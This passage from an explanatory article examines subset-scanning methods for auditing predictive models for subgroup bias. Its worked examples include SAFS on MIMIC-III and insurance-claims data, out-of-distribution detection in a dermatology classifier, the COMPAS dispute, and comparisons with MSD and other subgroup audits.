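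Here $\lVert o \rVert_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Four equal positive coefficients give an index of 0, while coefficients of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.25. The index depends on how the association is distributed among the values, but not on its overall strength.

This causes a problem for attributes with only two values. If Yule's Y is 0.19 for women, it must be −0.19 for men, and dividing each by the sum of their absolute values always gives ½ and −½. The formula as printed gives every two-valued attribute an index of 1.5, and ignoring the signs would give them all 0. Either way, two-valued attributes rank the same however closely they are related to the outcome, which matters in a bias audit because datasets often record sex and disability with two values.

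Tadesse and colleagues tested SAFS on two datasets, using the average outcome in each as the expectation. The first had 19,658 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III hospital records, with 41 attributes. The outcome was death within 28 days, which occurred in 17.2% of patients. The second had 185,000 claims from the insurer Allstate, with 109 anonymised attributes, and the outcome was a large loss.

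SAFS ranked the attributes in 3.3 seconds on MIMIC-III and 70.5 seconds on the claims data. The reported average speedups over existing methods are 81 and 104 times, but a few very slow methods dominate those averages. The slowest took over four and a half hours on the claims data. The fastest existing method took 11.3 seconds on MIMIC-III and 114.1 seconds on the claims data, so SAFS was about 3.4 and 1.6 times faster, respectively.

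To see whether the shortcut changed the result, the authors compared the subgroup it led to with the one from a full search. They measured overlap by dividing the number of records in both subgroups by the number in either. With 20 attributes, the overlap was 0.93 for MIMIC-III and 0.95 for the claims. Shorter lists did much worse on MIMIC-III:

| Attributes kept | Patients in the subgroup | Odds ratio | Overlap with the full search |
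|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,577 | 3.60 | 0.32 |
| 10 or 15 | 4,386 | 3.65 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 3,183 | 3.86 | 0.93 |
| 25 or more | 3,078 | 3.95 | 1.00 |

The odds ratios are similar, even though the scans that used shorter lists of attributes found largely different patients. This dataset evidently contains more than one large group with a high death rate, and the choice of attributes can determine which one the scan returns. A user can't tell from the odds ratio whether 15 attributes are enough, and running the full search to find out defeats the purpose of the shortcut.

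The claims data are an easier test because one value accounts for most of the deviation, so almost any reasonable ranking would do well. With ten attributes, the scan returned a description with a single value and an odds ratio of 8.52. The full search used 14 values from six attributes and reached only 9.30.

The earlier version of SAFS, which used odds ratios and a different measure of unevenness, also had only a small advantage in quality, so the main reason to use SAFS is speed. On MIMIC-III, Tadesse and colleagues compared the scores of the subgroups found with each selection method. With four attributes, SAFS reached 340.6, the best rival 339.2 and the full search 348.9. With 20 attributes, SAFS tied with two rivals.

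### Scanning inside a neural network

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues applied subset scanning to the inside of an image classifier in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021). They wanted to detect skin images unlike those in the classifier's training data, so that it would not give confident diagnoses for them. The classifier was DenseNet-121, a 2016 network design from an earlier generation of image models.

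The scan searches for a subset of the network's nodes, the small units that respond to an image, instead of a subgroup of people. Each node's responses to familiar images serve as the baseline. For a new image, the method calculates the share of familiar images that activated each node at least as strongly. It then finds the set of nodes in each layer whose responses are together the most surprising, and adds up the scores from eight layers. An image with a high total counts as unfamiliar.

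Kim and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the percent chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect detection gives 100. On photographs taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones, their best version, which altered each image slightly before the scan, scored 91.0, while two earlier methods scored 74.4 and 74.5. Without this alteration, scans of individual layers scored between 41.6 and 68.2, below both earlier methods.

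The same version failed on images of two diseases left out of the training data. It scored 47.6 for dermatofibroma, a benign growth, and 40.4 for vascular lesions, both worse than guessing. The simplest earlier method, which uses only the classifier's confidence in its answer, scored 80.9 and 73.2.

The authors also compared results by skin tone. The numbers of unfamiliar images are in brackets:

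| Unfamiliar images | Method | Light skin | Intermediate | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and phone photos | Best scan | 89.3 (986) | 92.0 (1,278) | 92.3 (326) |
| | Confidence only | 75.8 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Dermatofibroma | Best scan | 45.1 (171) | 51.8 (52) | 56.2 (10) |
| | Confidence only | 81.0 | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| Vascular lesions | Best scan | 38.4 (185) | 40.0 (58) | 78.7 (9) |
| | Confidence only | 72.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 |

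In all three tests, the scan detected unfamiliar images of dark skin more readily than those of light skin. The largest gap, for vascular lesions, rests on only nine images of dark skin. On the camera and phone photos, the score for dark skin was only 3 points higher. Kim and colleagues suggest that the training images included so little dark skin that the network treated dark skin itself as unfamiliar. If so, the higher scores don't mean that the detector works better for patients with dark skin, because it might also reject ordinary images of them that the classifier could have handled. Checking this would require the false-alarm rate for each skin tone.

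Kim and colleagues found this disparity by comparing the detector's performance across three skin-tone groups, as in a conventional fairness audit, rather than through the scan. They had defined the groups in advance from the brightness and yellowness of the healthy skin in each image.

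## How does scanning compare with group-fairness metrics and other subgroup audits?

A bias scan compares a model's predictions with the outcomes inside a subgroup, whereas demographic parity and equalised odds compare groups with each other. A model can therefore pass one and fail the other. The hospital classifier described earlier fails both demographic parity and equalised odds, but its predicted risks are right for both women and men, so a scan by sex would find nothing.

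The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model gives all 1,000 people in a dataset a risk of 0.30, and the outcome occurs in these numbers:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 250 (40%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Women | 50 of 250 (20%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Both sexes | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

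The model underestimates the risk for younger men and older women by 10 percentage points and overestimates it by 10 points for younger women and older men. These errors cancel out within each sex and each age group, so someone who checks one attribute at a time finds nothing wrong. Demographic parity and equalised odds hold even between the four combinations of sex and age group, because any cut-off selects either everyone or no one.

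A scan that reaches the younger men gives them a score of 5.6. This is strong evidence because two attributes with two values each define only nine subgroups. In a search of a million subgroups, chance alone could easily produce a higher score.

The scan may miss these subgroups, though. If it starts from all 1,000 people, narrowing to one sex or one age group leaves the observed rate at 30% and the score at zero, so the search stops. If it starts from older men, it can switch to older women or younger men in one step. Starting from any single cell (one sex and one age group) leads to a high-risk one. Four of the nine possible starting subgroups are single cells, so if all nine are equally likely, the chance that none of ten random starts is a single cell is less than 1%.

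### Which metric a scan tests

The bias scan is closest to calibration, but it compares totals for a subgroup instead of checking each level of predicted risk separately, so overestimates for some people can offset underestimates for others. An auditor can reduce this problem by including bands of predicted risk among the attributes.

The same search can test other metrics if the auditor changes what goes into it. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, do this for error rates. To find subgroups with a high false positive rate, they keep only the people who did not have the outcome and scan for those whom the classifier flagged unusually often. The same idea extends to demographic parity. For a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, the options are:

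| Deviation from | People scanned | Outcome | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Everyone | Reoffended | Each person's predicted risk |
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Flagged | Share of everyone flagged |
| Equal false positive rates | Those who did not reoffend | Flagged | Share of these people flagged |
| Equal true positive rates | Those who reoffended | Flagged | Share of these people flagged |

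### The COMPAS dispute

Audits of COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, show why the choice of metric matters. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk. Zhang and Neill scanned ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants and found no significant predictive bias by race.

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, so Zhang and Neill first used a logistic regression to turn them into probabilities. Their first scans picked out people with many previous offences and people with none. They then added the number of previous offences to the model and scanned again:

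| Model | Subgroup | People | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score only | More than five previous offences | 1,215 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| COMPAS score only | No previous offences | 2,085 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Score and previous offences | Men under 25 | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score and previous offences | Women charged with misdemeanours, with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

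The finding about young men is the more convincing of the last two. About 110 more of them reoffended than the model predicted, and the p-value was below 0.005. The women's subgroup is much smaller, and its p-value was 0.035. It is also hard to see why the model would be wrong about women with scores of 3 and 6 but not those with 4 and 5, so that list of scores is probably partly due to chance.

None of this refutes ProPublica's complaint, which was about error rates. According to *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, COMPAS rated 42% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 20% of other defendants who did not. Calibrated predictions can still produce this gap if the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data used in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), 52% of Black defendants and 39% of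 white defendants reoffended. Calibrated predictions must therefore be higher on average for Black defendants, so more of them tend to score above a fixed cut-off, including people who do not reoffend.

Menghani and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Everyone has a 51% chance of reoffending in group A and a 49% chance in group B, and the model predicts both probabilities correctly. With a cut-off of 50%, the false positive rate is 100% in group A and zero in group B. A bias scan would find nothing wrong, but few people would accept such different treatment for a two-percentage-point difference in risk.

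They propose allowing a gap in false positive rates of up to $\lambda$ times the gap in underlying risk. The 51% and 49% groups would pass only if $\lambda$ were at least 50. If the risks were 99% and 1%, a $\lambda$ of just over 1 would be enough. Users set $\lambda$ according to how they weigh wrongly flagging someone, missing someone who will reoffend, and treating groups unequally. This seems better than requiring equal error rates regardless of the difference in risk, but the verdict then depends on a number that reasonable people will disagree about.

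### What a full search adds

Supporters of scanning argue that auditors should look beyond protected attributes, and the COMPAS results support them. A search by race, sex and age could have found the men under 25, but not the people with more than five previous offences. *Beyond Protected Attributes* argues that an analysis of only gender and disability might have missed the pattern among Open University students, which involved course load and region.

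However, a full search can miss a real but modest bias against a protected group. With more subgroups to choose from, chance produces higher top scores, so the bias may no longer be significant. Another subgroup may also score higher than the protected group. An auditor with a specific concern about race should therefore run a separate scan of the protected attributes and correct for having run two tests.

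Even a full search depends on several choices:

- **Attributes:** A scan can't find bias against disabled people as a group if the data don't record disability.
- **Bands:** In the four-cell example, putting all ages in one band would hide the problem completely.
- **Outcome:** A new arrest and a new conviction are different measures of reoffending, and a model may predict one better than the other.
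- **Expectation:** Adding previous offences to the COMPAS model changed which subgroups Zhang and Neill found.
- **Penalty:** Their complexity penalty removed race from the descriptions of two subgroups.

### Objections and replies

A bias scan treats the recorded outcomes as correct, but they may be wrong. Ceccon and colleagues note that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people, and that poor access to care leaves some patients' illnesses undiagnosed. Suppose 30% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch 50% of offenders in one and 80% in the other. The recorded rates will be 15% and 24%. A model that predicts those rates is perfectly calibrated to the records, so a scan finds nothing. If a fairer model gave both neighbourhoods the same risk, the scan could report that the model underestimated the risk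 in the heavily policed neighbourhood.

Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues give a partial reply in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (2023). They study models whose training data exaggerate how often an outcome occurs in some subgroup. If the data double the odds, a model that learns from them will predict 0.46 for people whose true risk is 0.30. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a bias scan will detect any such exaggeration given enough data. But one of those assumptions is that the outcomes used in the audit are unbiased. Scanning can therefore help an auditor who has more accurate outcome data than the model's developer had, such as laboratory results instead of recorded diagnoses, but not one who relies on the same flawed records.

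Equalised odds has the same weakness. Demographic parity avoids it by ignoring outcomes, but therefore can't distinguish a biased prediction from an accurate one.

Another objection is that a deviation may have a legitimate explanation. *FairTest* (2015), a method for finding unwarranted associations in software, addresses this by separating protected attributes from "explanatory" ones, which are acceptable reasons to treat people differently. An auditor can then compare people who are alike on the explanatory attributes, much as the Alabama study of court fines compared people facing the same charge. This works only if the explanatory attribute is fair. If prosecutors bring harsher charges against one group, comparing people with the same charge will hide the disparity.

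A full search may also return a subgroup that no law protects. In data on credit customers, Zhang and Neill's scan picked out 825 people who had used more than 15% of their credit limit and had made late payments of three different lengths. The model predicted that 90% of them would fall seriously behind, but only 79% did. Few people would call this discrimination, but a lender that refused the 1% of customers whom the model ranked as riskiest would have turned away many of these people because of a fault in the model. They made up 470 of the 496 people in that 1%, and correcting their predicted odds reduced the 470 to 286.

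Finally, reporting only the top subgroup can miss others. In the four-cell example, younger men and older women have the same score, but no single description covers both without including everyone, so one run can report only one of them. The other can be found by correcting the model for the first subgroup and scanning again, as Zhang and Neill did with COMPAS. But each correction changes the model, so later results depend on earlier ones. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) argues that finding a disparity between subgroups does not justify using those same subgroups to reduce bias, and that doing so may make matters worse.

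### Auditing a chosen protected class

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* introduced Conditional Bias Scan, the method most similar to the bias scan, in 2023. The auditor chooses a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a fairness metric. The method then uses similar people outside the class to estimate what would have happened to each member if membership made no difference. It scans for the subgroup of the class whose actual results differ most clearly from those estimates.

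This lets it detect that a model treats Black women worse than comparable women of other races, even if the model's predictions are no further from the outcomes for Black women than for the population as a whole. It can also test error rates or calibration, for either predicted probabilities or yes-or-no decisions.

On COMPAS, the scans for unequal error rates found a significant disparity, strongest among Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44% of Black men high-risk, compared with 19% of other men. The calibration scans found no significant bias against Black defendants. They did find that men aged 25 or over with at most five previous offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores and records. This fits Zhang and Neill's finding that COMPAS underestimated young men's risk of reoffending.

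The method's extra flexibility requires more assumptions. Its estimates are reliable only if the models behind them are good, and like the original scan, it may miss the highest-scoring subgroup. In simulations, its error-rate scans also reported bias when groups had different underlying risks but the predictions were well calibrated. Whether those reports are false alarms depends on which metric the auditor thinks is right.

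### Guaranteeing the worst subgroup

Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) offers a stronger guarantee. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, look for the subgroup whose share of one population differs most from its share of another, such as accepted and rejected applicants. In the loan example from the first section, young blue people make up none of the 100 accepted applicants and 20 of the 100 rejected ones, a discrepancy of 0.20. But the other three subgroups have the same discrepancy:

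| Subgroup | Accepted | Compared with the overall rate of 50% | Discrepancy | Scan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young blue | 0 of 20 | 10 fewer | 0.20 | 13.9 |
| Old blue | 30 of 40 | 10 more | 0.20 | 5.2 |
| Young green | 30 of 40 | 10 more | 0.20 | 5.2 |
| Old green | 40 of 100 | 10 fewer | 0.20 | 2.0 |

The discrepancy is the same in every row because it depends on how many decisions are out of line, which is always ten. The scan is more useful in this example because its score reflects the strength of the evidence, and the rejection of all 20 young blue applicants is much harder to attribute to chance than 40 acceptances out of 100. MSD also does not use predicted probabilities, so it is closer to demographic parity than to calibration.

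Its advantage is that it can prove it has found the subgroup with the largest discrepancy in the data. It uses mixed-integer optimisation, which rules out whole sets of possibilities without checking each one. In tests on US census data, it almost always finished within ten minutes. But its descriptions of subgroups are simpler than MDSS's, because they allow at most one value of each attribute. Four attributes with five values each give 1,296 such descriptions, compared with 923,521 for MDSS.

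The worst subgroup in a sample may not be the worst one in the population. Němeček and colleagues prove that the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes, but their bound is loose. With 14 yes-or-no attributes and 10,000 people in each population, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the true maximum is no more than 0.16 above the sample maximum.

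Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) offer MSD as a software toolkit in *humancompatible.detect* and criticise the version of MDSS in AI Fairness 360. They say that this version defines bias in a non-standard way, that it is unclear how much data it needs, and that it is not guaranteed to find the best subgroup. The last criticism is correct and the second is reasonable. The first is weaker, since comparing predicted with observed rates is a familiar way to check a model.

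### Choosing a minimum size

MDSS trades off a subgroup's size against its deviation in a single score. The method in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user set a minimum size, then looks for the subgroup whose outcomes deviate most from the overall distribution. This makes it more an alternative to automatic stratification than to the bias scan.

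They assume that the population divides into blocks within which everyone has the same distribution of outcomes. They prove that, for any minimum subgroup size, there is a best subgroup made up of whole blocks plus part of at most one other. A subgroup can therefore combine people with separate descriptions, such as younger women and older men in the four-cell example. MDSS can't include both of those groups without including everyone.

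Although the theorem is exact, the software is approximate because it has to estimate the blocks from data, and choosing the best combination of them is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. Yang and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step. It found the most deviating subgroup in 78 of 95 tests against four other methods, on 19 datasets with numerical outcomes.

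### Direct comparisons

None of the papers on these newer methods compares its method with MDSS or the bias scan, so there is no experimental evidence that any of them would find more bias. In simulations based on COMPAS data, Conditional Bias Scan identified biased subgroups more accurately than GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost. But the simulated biases affected subgroups of exactly the form that Conditional Bias Scan searches for, and its advantage shrank when the bias affected the whole protected class.

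Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, also tested GerryFair, which looks for subgroups with unusual selection rates and gives more weight to larger ones. They prove that GerryFair's measure and MSD always pick the same worst subgroup if they search the same set. When their optimiser searched the same kind of subgroups as GerryFair, it consistently found more unfair ones, so a model could pass GerryFair's audit and still exceed the limit.

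Zhang and Neill compared the bias scan with an older approach, the lasso, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful terms. They applied the lasso to the gaps between predictions and outcomes in simulated data, in which they had biased 100 records. The lasso detected the bias more often than the scan when it was concentrated in a single combination of two or three attribute values. When the bias was spread over several related combinations, the scan did better, detecting it about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for the lasso. When the bias covered eight combinations of three values, the scan identified about 75% of the affected records and the lasso 35%.
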